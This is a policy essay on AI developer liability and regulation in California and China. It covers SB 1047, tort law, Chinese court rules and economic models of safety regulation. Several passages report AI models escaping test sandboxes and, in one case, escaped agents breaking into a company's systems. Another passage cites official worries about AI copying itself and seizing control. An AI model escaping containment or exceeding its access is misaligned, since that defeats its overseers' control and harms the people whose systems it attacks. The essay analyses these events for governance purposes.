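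Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so open-weight developers could comply. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

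These duties were close to what Altman had proposed, and in some ways lighter:

| | Altman's proposals in 2023 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above a threshold of capability or computing power | Models above thresholds of computing power and cost |
| Permission to release | Federal agency grants a licence | No licence; the developer judges the risk |
| Safety tests | Models must pass set tests | Developer designs its own tests |
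| Outside check | Independent audits | Independent audit every year |
| Main sanction | Loss of licence | Lawsuit by the state attorney general |

#### Liability under the bill

The bill relied on reasonable care, the standard of negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison could have raised standards, because one company's improvement would make its rivals look careless, or lowered them if every company cut back together.

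If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could be up to $10 million, or 2% of the bill's $500 million threshold for a critical harm. Damages were a greater financial threat, because the attorney general could also sue for them and the bill didn't cap them.

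Developers couldn't have used contracts to pass this liability on to their customers. If affiliated companies had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying, a court could have made them pay jointly. That would have kept developers from using corporate structure to become judgment-proof, but it wouldn't have helped against a developer that had too little money to pay.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists several amended versions, the last two from 19 and 22 August 2024. Until that month, the bill would have let the attorney general seek fines for a violation that had harmed nobody and posed no immediate threat. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough, which sounded to them like a guarantee. They would also have risked perjury charges if they lied about compliance. The August amendments removed all three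 provisions, along with a proposed state regulator for frontier models. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

Without early fines, a bill about catastrophes depended more heavily on the threat of paying afterwards, which is weakest against judgment-proof companies.

### Who opposed it, and on what grounds

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill amid concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

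Meta, which releases its Llama models with open weights, raised the objection that most directly concerned liability. It argued that the bill would discourage such releases because a developer might be held liable for what other people did with a model after modifying it. The final text limited this risk by treating anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model as a separate developer. The original developer could still be liable when a modification cost less, and removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million.

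Anthropic objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped most of that enforcement and relied on liability after an incident, with courts considering the quality of a company's safety protocol. The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic thus accepted a binding duty that would have applied to its own models, after helping to weaken it. This is still better evidence of developers' self-interest in safety rules than anything in the 2023 commitments.

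OpenAI's objections were about competition and national security. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal regulation that would keep the United States in the lead. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that the company argued the bill could drive talent out of California and that only a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over rivals such as China. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which two former OpenAI researchers criticized the company's opposition.

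Congress was not close to passing a national law like SB 1047 in 2024, so blocking the California bill meant there would be no binding rule for the time being. OpenAI's warning about talent resembled the concern about relocation that Askell and colleagues had raised while working at the company.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) likewise predicted that SB 1047 would hinder investment and weaken the country's technological leadership. The firm invests in start-ups, which regulatory capture is supposed to hurt, and it opposed the bill despite the high thresholds. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted to use the bill against start-ups, they would have had no reason to oppose it.

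Musk called the decision difficult but said California should probably pass the bill, comparing it to the regulation of other products that might endanger the public. His AI company, xAI, was spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI, and the bill would have covered xAI if its models passed the thresholds. A company that is behind may also gain from rules that slow the leader, so his motive is unclear.

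### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to its focus on model size. He argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting.

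He mentioned neither liability nor China. He said California had a role in matters touching national security, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress didn't act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. His message therefore doesn't directly support the view that fear of losing to China killed the bill, though lobbying may have influenced him in ways he didn't mention.

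Newsom's main objection, that the bill covered only large models, is hard to reconcile with the worry about capture, because a law that also covered small models would burden the start-ups that the thresholds protected. The commentator thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also thought Newsom's description made the duties sound heavier than they were, since they mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

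### What tort law already demanded

Even without SB 1047, developers had a duty of care under tort law, the body of law under which people sue for injuries. In an essay for Lawfare four months before the veto, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explained that a developer owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never used its products. They gave three examples of harm for which a careless developer might have to pay:

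- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A criminal uses a model that has no effective safeguards to build a worm.

Product liability might add to this duty, and in many states it is at least partly strict. But the few courts that had considered the question had mostly decided that software is not a "product" unless it comes inside a physical object. Courts were also reluctant to expand the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability, and they usually did not apply that liability to a maker for a dangerous object it had already sold. So in 2024, developers mainly faced liability for negligence.

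#### Causation and misuse

A victim has to connect the developer's carelessness to the injury. If a criminal steals someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that the criminal used AI, let alone which model. Even if the victim does, several companies may have adapted the model or supplied the service the criminal used to access it. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, traceable to the model.

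When a criminal misuses a product, the company that made it usually isn't liable if it couldn't have foreseen the crime. AI developers would struggle to claim this because they have often warned publicly about misuse. A plaintiff could quote Altman's suggestion to the Senate that models able to help create biological agents should need a licence. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts can interpret foreseeability flexibly, and that some have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. They expected states to reach different answers for AI.

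#### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that AI could cause harm so large that no company could pay for it. He proposed that when a model causes a smaller accident, courts should add punitive damages to cover the risk of catastrophe that the developer also took.

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, but the developer could pay only a small part of a trillion-dollar bill. Under Weil's approach, a court dealing with the $10 million accident would add $1 billion in punitive damages. Because that accident has a one in ten chance, the developer's expected payment rises by $100 million, matching the expected harm from the catastrophe. Weil's approach extends Shavell's idea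 of multiplying damages when injurers often escape liability.

Under the proposal, courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened, on which experts disagree widely. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the California statute that SB 1047 relied on requires oppression, fraud or malice. The award in the example is also 100 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, though judges may consider harm that nearly happened. Finally, courts could award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe only if a smaller accident happened first.

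#### Why liability came second to regulation

According to the Lawfare essay, tort law helps, but someone forced to choose between it and regulation should probably choose regulation. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses, and harm to an election may not give anyone a claim for compensation. Most cases settle, so courts develop new rules slowly. The effect of liability also depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, while a safety rule applies regardless of that estimate. That difference matters because the developers most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the risk.

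Liability has some advantages over regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it was harder for an industry to capture many courts than one agency, and courts can adapt to new technology case by case. Liability and regulation also reinforce each other, because courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. SB 1047 would not have given victims a new right to sue, but it could have made their existing claims easier to win. A developer that could easily afford the fines might therefore still have good reason to oppose such a bill.

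Negligence law can also discourage a company from looking for risks, because its findings may help a victim prove that it knew of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislators require companies to investigate and document risks, or count doing so in their favour. SB 1047 would have done both. After the veto, a California developer considering a safety test still had to weigh what it might learn against the chance that the results would be used against it in court.

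## Chinese developers under state rules and courts (2021 to 2026)

Chinese developers had been under binding AI rules for two and a half years when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Outsiders can't tell how hard those companies had lobbied for or against the rules. They can more easily see who can hold a Chinese developer responsible for an unsafe model, and whether developers do more for safety than the law requires.

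### From news feeds to AI agents

China began by regulating the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies adopted the rules at the end of 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, must not use their habits to charge some of them unreasonably more than others, and must promote content that fits official values. A company whose service can sway public opinion must also file details of its algorithm with the CAC.

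Rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023. A company that offers tools for imitating faces or voices must verify its users' identities, label output that could mislead the public, and prompt users to get consent from the people they imitate.

The CAC's first draft of rules on generative AI, in April 2023, would have required a chatbot's output to be true and accurate. The final version, in force since August 2023, only requires companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. Both changes helped developers a great deal, the first because nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never makes mistakes.

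Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a marker hidden in the file.

Next, in December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that act as friends or partners. According to *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026), providers would have to notice signs of extreme distress or addiction and step in, for example by suggesting professional help or letting a person take over the conversation. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The final rules took effect in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. They deal with the kind of harm that Matthew Raine described to the US Senate.

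In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning ministry and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

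#### What the state was worried about

Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes the aims of the early rules as Party control over information, technological self-sufficiency and content that matches "socialist core values". A recommendation feed or chatbot can spread a banned idea to millions, and officials treat that as a threat to social stability. Protecting customers from unfair prices was a smaller part of the same rules.

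Official documents began to mention loss of control in September 2024, when a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such a system might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then linked the framework's new principle of "preventing loss of control" to threats to human survival. The frameworks are nonbinding guidance, but the agent policy turned part of this concern into demands on developers.

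By September 2026 the worry had become more immediate. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. As The Standard also notes, the government has been pushing AI into every industry since early 2026, so an AI failure at home would damage a policy to which it is heavily committed. The Chinese state thus has its own reasons to regulate AI, as Sheehan argued, and they don't depend on what developers want.

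### What one filing involves

A hypothetical Hangzhou company that wants to launch a general-purpose chatbot would first need a security assessment and a completed filing, because the public could use the chatbot to form and spread opinions.

A technical standard from February 2024, known as TC260-003, sets out what to test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks are violations of socialist core values, such as undermining national unity, and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. If more than 5% of the material from a data source is illegal or harmful, it can't train on that source. The main pass marks are:

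| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

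The last test detects chatbots that avoid giving prohibited answers by refusing every question. A chatbot should still be able to answer ordinary questions about Chinese history or the country's political system.

The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, keyword list, test questions and instructions for data labelers. Officials try the chatbot before passing the file to the CAC in Beijing. The review can take months, and the company can't offer the chatbot to the Chinese public until it ends.

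If an approved chatbot later produces illegal content, the company has to stop the content, correct the model and report the problem. Officials can order changes or suspend the service. Under the draft rules on AI companions, a provider would also need a new security assessment after a major technical change, or when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

A developer in this position has a strong reason to prevent politically embarrassing answers, because a single one could make it lose the whole Chinese market. But a company could meet all the pass marks with a model that can escape a test environment or help someone break into a computer network, because none of the marks measures these dangerous abilities.

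### What developers gain, and how much say they have

The main thing a developer gains from a filing is permission to operate in a market with little foreign competition. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and several major products came out once the rules took effect. That was costly, but Chinese rivals had to wait too, and customers had few foreign chatbots to turn to. In the earlier illustration, the developer's gain from a safety rule shrank as more business went abroad. Inside China that share is close to zero, so a shared rule should be cheap for developers to accept. (The delay did not stop Chinese models from rivalling American ones by 2026.)

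Developers also compete for customers abroad, where the CAC's rules on generative AI give them no such protection. A company that earns most of its money from foreign users has less to gain from a rule that holds back only its Chinese rivals.

Industry experts help write the technical standards that turn the rules into numerical requirements. If a standard required 99% of answers to be acceptable instead of 90%, some companies might never launch. A developer on the drafting committee could argue for a test it can pass or for one its weaker rivals would fail, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

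#### Industry as co-regulator

Wu argues that technology companies in both countries now regulate AI alongside central and local governments. His clearest example in China is Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, which writes its own rules for buyers and sellers, investigates breaches and punishes them. Courts treat these rules as binding. AI companies also supply software to courts. In July 2024, a Shenzhen court began using a system, built on a local company's language model, that recommends orders to the judge. Wu thinks courts will come to depend on such companies for updates and security, which gives the companies influence over the courts.

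Companies can also take advantage of differences between local governments. Shenzhen's government wants AI products on the market quickly, while Beijing's puts more weight on public services and social stability. According to Wu, companies use their influence with local officials to exploit gaps in the rules, much as American companies lobby state governments.

This shows that Chinese companies do more than take orders, but it is weaker evidence that they shape safety rules for frontier models. Taobao polices its customers, and a company willing to do that may still resist limits on itself. The Party also has influence inside the companies. Wu reports that by 2023 more than 92% of large companies in China had a Party cell, a group of Party members that watches over the board's decisions.

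Some of Wu's evidence points to a domestic race. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, many without enough money or computing power, and a weak economy pushed them to sell products before the technology was ready. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that China needed only two or three high-quality models. If Li is right, most of these companies are competing for a few places, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more competitors often reduces safety.

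#### Is the leniency deliberate?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the rules look stricter than they are. She says they give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and investors that the government supports AI. This approach, which she calls strategically lenient, may help Chinese companies in the short run, but she warns that regulation could fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters.

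The softening of the 2023 draft fits her argument, as does the statement by China's top judge to the legislature that courts had allowed a "margin for error". More recent enforcement fits it less well. Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes tougher enforcement that year, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors.

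Still, a count of 14,000 products probably includes many small apps, and it is weak evidence of how officials treat a leading developer. The government can be strict about the content chatbots produce for the public and lenient about other harms. If so, Zhang is right about the harms that matter most for frontier safety, at least until the agent standard arrives.

### The Supreme People's Court on liability

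On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on AI disputes, which contain 24 articles for lower courts. The National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* describes the Opinions as guidance on applying existing law, and they don't create a new kind of liability.

Under Article 3, fault liability applies unless a statute says otherwise. Hunton's *China's Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes* lists what judges should consider in deciding whether a company was at fault: how its AI was used, how independently the AI acted, how open the company was about the technology, how large the risk was, what the company did to prevent harm, and whether the user could have foreseen and controlled the harm.

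The exceptions come from older statutes. The Product Quality Law makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes that a company which misused someone's data was at fault, and leaves the company to prove that it wasn't. Put together with the court's special guidance on chatbots and open-source software, the position is roughly this:

| What caused the harm | Type of liability | What decides the case |
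|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or other online AI service | Fault | Whether the company took reasonable care |
| A robot, car or other physical product with AI | Strict | Whether the product was defective |
| Misuse of personal data | Presumed fault | Whether the company can prove it was not at fault |
| Chatbot output that defames someone or invades their privacy | Liability after notice | Whether the provider acted promptly once told |
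| Free open-source code with its risks disclosed | Possible exemption | Whether the developer met the conditions |

The rule in the fourth row adapts an older one that required websites to delete unlawful content after a complaint. Chang Tsi & Partners explain that a chatbot may have no fixed content to delete, so the provider has to stop generating the material and block the prompts that produce it. A user who deliberately tricks a chatbot into producing such material is also liable. The rule gives a provider a reason to answer complaints quickly, but much less reason to prevent the first injury.

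#### When an AI product is defective

Only AI in a physical form counts as a product under Article 9. A self-driving car qualifies, and a chatbot on a website doesn't. The victim has to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous to people or property. In the Chinese text, which the legal website Mondaq reproduces, the court tells judges to consider:

- the product's nature and purpose
- its ability to learn by itself
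- how its maker has updated it
- how much control the user had
- whether it met national and industry standards

Judges should look especially closely at whether the producer and seller honestly explained the product's suitable uses, limits and foreseeable risks, and gave clear warnings. Meeting the standards helps a company, but according to Mondaq it isn't a safe harbour, so a court could still find the product defective.

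Strict liability may be less strict in practice than it sounds, because warnings count for so much. In 2023 a court in Taizhou rejected a claim about a car whose automatic emergency brake couldn't detect vehicles coming from the side. The court called this a technical limitation and noted that the manual had disclosed it. The driver was liable because he had kept accelerating, and the system was designed to let acceleration override the brake. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, contrast the ruling with another driver-assistance case, in which the court found an electric car defective. A manufacturer could respond to the Taizhou ruling by improving the brake, but it would be cheaper to improve the warnings in the manual.

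#### The chatbot that promised compensation

Chinese courts had been working out rules for AI services before the Opinions appeared. The best-known case is the Hangzhou case mentioned earlier, which began in early 2025 when a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and insisted the information was true when he tried to correct it. The chatbot then told him that he would get 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

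According to CTILS, the court first found that the company had not promised him anything, because an AI system has no legal standing to make a promise and nothing showed that the company had meant to make one through it. The court then chose fault liability over strict liability. It decided that a chatbot is a service, partly because it has no stable, standardised quality that anyone could inspect. It also said that strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation.

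The remaining question was whether the company had been careless. The court required accuracy measures that met the market average, and found that the company had used several layers of safeguards. It also counted the company's completed filing in its favour. Liang hadn't shown any actual loss either, so the case would have been weak under almost any rule. Neither side appealed.

Developers can rely less on the ruling if their chatbots deal with health, psychological counselling or emotional companionship, because the court said that providers in these fields must meet higher technical requirements. The court also didn't have to decide what a company would owe if a false answer led to a death.

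Like SB 1047's comparison between rival safety protocols, a standard based on the market average can fall as well as rise.

#### Where courts have been tougher

The same Hangzhou court was stricter with an image-generation platform in 2024. It held that the platform had contributed to its users' copyright infringement, and that platforms should use filters, warnings and watermarks to protect well-known works. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided China's first case about an AI-generated voice. According to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), the court ruled that copying an identifiable person's voice without consent can infringe their rights.

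In both cases, a known victim could point to an imitation and say who had made it, but the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who was responsible. So Chinese courts put most pressure on developers over harms that are easy to trace, and American courts are likely to do the same.

Under the Opinions, if a company refuses without good reason to hand over relevant documents or data it holds, the court may accept the other side's account of their contents. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how it trained the model. The Legal 500's *China's New AI Dispute Rules* (2026) advises companies to keep training-data inventories, logs and records of internal decisions for this reason. These records would also help engineers find out why a model went wrong.

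### Courts against regulators

Regulators are a far greater threat to Chinese developers than lawsuits are. Chang Tsi & Partners counted just over 60 publicly reported AI cases in China by August 2026, some of them over who owned the copyright in AI-generated work. Many more disputes may have gone unreported, but a single user's claim can be as small as the 9,999 yuan Liang sought.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot earns its developer one million yuan a day and is suspended for 30 days. The developer would lose 30 million yuan, as much as it would from losing about 3,000 claims the size of Liang's. A developer trying to limit its losses would put far more effort into satisfying the CAC than into avoiding lawsuits.

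Courts could increase the pressure on developers without awarding large damages. Article 8 of the Opinions lets a judge order a provider to stop a service if someone is about to suffer harm to their personal rights that would be hard to repair. But the order must not go further than necessary, so a judge would be more likely to order the provider to block one kind of output than to shut down the chatbot.

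Chinese courts also have less freedom to go against the government's policy on AI. Wu notes that they lack independence from the Party, and that local governments, which control their budgets and appointments, sometimes intervene to protect local companies. He cites Angela Zhang's research on the Hangzhou Internet Court, in the home city of Taobao's owner, Alibaba. In the e-commerce cases she studied, from 2019 to 2021, the court held Taobao liable in only 1% and upheld the platforms' rules and penalties in more than 98%. A victim suing a large local company over harm from AI would have reason to worry, although Taobao may have had the better argument in most of these cases.

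Liability in China also depends partly on the regulator. The Hangzhou court treated the company's filing as evidence of care, so passing the state's tests helped the company in court as well as with the regulator. If those tests leave out a danger, such as a model's ability to hack, a court that relies on them may overlook it too. In Shavell's analysis, liability is useful because companies often know more about their risks than officials do. Liability loses some of this advantage when courts judge companies by the risks officials chose to test.

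A Chinese developer therefore has a strong selfish reason to obey the rules, but a much weaker one to go beyond them.

### Promises and practice

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. The companies promised to red-team their models for dangers, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up safety teams. These promises resemble the ones American companies made at the White House 17 months earlier, and both are weak in that they set no penalty for companies that break them. A Chinese company may also find it hard to refuse a state-backed body, so outsiders can't tell much from its signature about whether it wanted to sign.

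Costly changes to a product are more informative. In October 2026 one Chinese developer made such a change.

#### What happened before Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined the model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking tasks, but it was the best open-weight model so far, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

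In August the American security firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped from the British institute's sandbox, a closed test environment. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that the model didn't go on to attack other organisations, whereas escaped American models had done so in the preceding weeks. The firm's chief executive, Yaron Singer, complained that Kimi K3 was publicly available without guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model".

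On 1 September, Wang Lihong warned about models that get out of sandboxes. In October, the government proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. About a week later, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

#### What Moonshot removed, and what it cost

Moonshot found hacking material mixed into the data for the middle stage of training and into the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. It removed this material from both and kept the general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

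Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the changes scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said the new model still did better than its predecessor.

The commercial cost is harder to judge. Some customers want a model that will work on security problems. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to investigate after escaped OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The American models were too restricted to be as useful. A Chinese developer that weakens its model's cyber skills gives up some of this advantage, though Moonshot kept the general programming skills that most customers pay for.

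#### Why Moonshot might have done it

No Chinese law in force required the change. The draft export controls were still open for public comment, and they came too late to have caused it, because a company can't retrain such a large model in a week. But Moonshot may have heard about the draft earlier or responded to officials' warnings. It also had a commercial reason to act after the bad publicity in August, particularly if it wanted Western customers. Its researchers may also have thought that publishing a first-rate hacking tool was wrong.

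By the tests set out at the start, this is the best Chinese evidence that a developer will do costly safety work before a regulator demands it. But it covers only one company and one kind of danger, and the cost was modest. It also doesn't show whether Moonshot would want the same limit applied to its rivals, and the argument that self-interest can lead to regulation depends on developers wanting that.

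Moonshot's stated aim also leaves it a lot of room because it depends on where the frontier is. If another company releases a stronger model, Moonshot can release one that is better at hacking without breaking its word. Each developer could follow the same policy while the abilities available to criminals kept growing. A binding limit on what open-weight models can do would prevent this, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

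### Whether open weights weaken the incentive

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models private. This affects how much of the harm from a model falls on its developer. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a safeguard. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy, and others can remove the safeguards. A victim will also find it harder to trace the harm to the developer.

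Suppose a model would cause $100 million of harm, and testing that costs $10 million would halve it. If the developer expects to pay for 40% of the harm, testing saves it $20 million and is worth doing. If it publishes the weights and expects to pay for only 5%, testing saves it $2.5 million, and a company that cares only about money will skip it. The total harm is the same, but with published weights more of it may fall on people in other countries, who are unlikely to sue in a Chinese court.

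The CAC has less control over a developer that only publishes weights. Its rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so whoever runs the chatbot has to file. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and offers it to customers in Brazil doesn't have to file with the CAC.

The Supreme People's Court has also made open release legally safer. Under Article 13 of the Opinions, judges are to give open-source developers suitable exemptions from liability, depending on the licence, the security measures and how much the developer disclosed. If a developer gives away code modules for building AI software and publicly explains their functions and security risks, a court may find it not liable if someone else uses them to cause harm. A developer may therefore gain protection by disclosing a risk, even if it does nothing to reduce it.

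The exemption is in an article about open-source software and code modules, and courts haven't settled whether it covers the complete weights of a frontier model. Under Article 2, judges are supposed to consider the differences between open and closed models in how far their risks spread and how well anyone can control them. A judge could excuse Moonshot because it no longer controls the copies, or blame it for giving up control of something dangerous.

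In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, the legal scholar Hong Wu (2026) supports an exemption for AI systems that are fully open-source and non-commercial, while accepting that open release may increase misuse. A company like Moonshot, which also sells access to its models, might not qualify for this narrower exemption.

Open release gives developers a reason to be more careful, because they can't recall the weights and have to deal with any danger before publication. Removing hacking material from the training data suits open-weight models because there is no filter for users to switch off, although someone with enough data and computing power could train the skill back in. An open-weight model also stays linked to its developer's name wherever it is used, as Moonshot found in August.

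These pressures matter more as open models improve. The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models was shrinking, and warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare before today's best abilities became available without the same safeguards. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that open models can look stronger on narrow tests than they are in general, so the danger may come a little later than the scores suggest.

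The draft export controls could change Chinese developers' incentives more than any court has. If officials decided that publishing weights openly counted as exporting them, a developer that released a model with banned hacking abilities would be breaking the law, regardless of who later misused the model or where the victims lived.

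## Models of when a developer gains from being regulated (2025 and 2026)

A developer may take a precaution on its own, as Moonshot did, but it will only want a law that also binds its rivals if it would be better off under that law. Recent economic models analyze when that is the case. Their results differ for the company that trains the underlying AI model, largely because they use different assumptions about how customers pay that company.

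### One developer and one specialist

A company that sells software to hospitals rarely trains its own frontier model. It usually adapts one that a larger company has trained. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* treats this as a game between a general-purpose developer, which trains the model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The game has five steps:

1. The government announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
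2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer trains the model and makes it safe up to some level.
4. The specialist adds as much further safety as it chooses.
5. The product goes on sale, and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, buyers pay only for safety, so revenue rises in step with the product's final safety level. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost is the square of the amount, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. With every constant set to 1 and revenue split equally, each company's profit is:

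profit = ½ × final safety − (own contribution)²

Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

#### How a weak rule can lower safety

Suppose a law now requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it reaches without the law. The product's safety then falls to 0.49, because the developer knows that the specialist must reach that level however safe the model is when the specialist receives it. If the developer contributes nothing, it saves 0.0625 in costs, and its share of the revenue falls by only 0.005. The specialist has to do all the safety work and makes almost no profit, though it still does better than by not taking part.

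Safety can fall further, by almost a quarter, because with an equal split any rule set between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone has the same effect. If the rule is set below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it carries on as before.

In the paper's own version of this case, the companies negotiate the revenue split after they learn of the rule. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and all of the profit, and safety still falls to 0.49. The paper also proves that, for any split that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety.

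#### Why both companies may want a rule

If the law instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
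| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The companies can't get this result by promising each other to add 0.5. Once the developer has kept its promise, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.25, as the third row shows. The developer would then earn less than if it had never made the deal, so it doesn't make the larger contribution. A law that binds both companies makes their promises believable by removing the option of breaking them. Economists call such a law a commitment device. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* concludes that rational companies would seek out such a rule, and suggests that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

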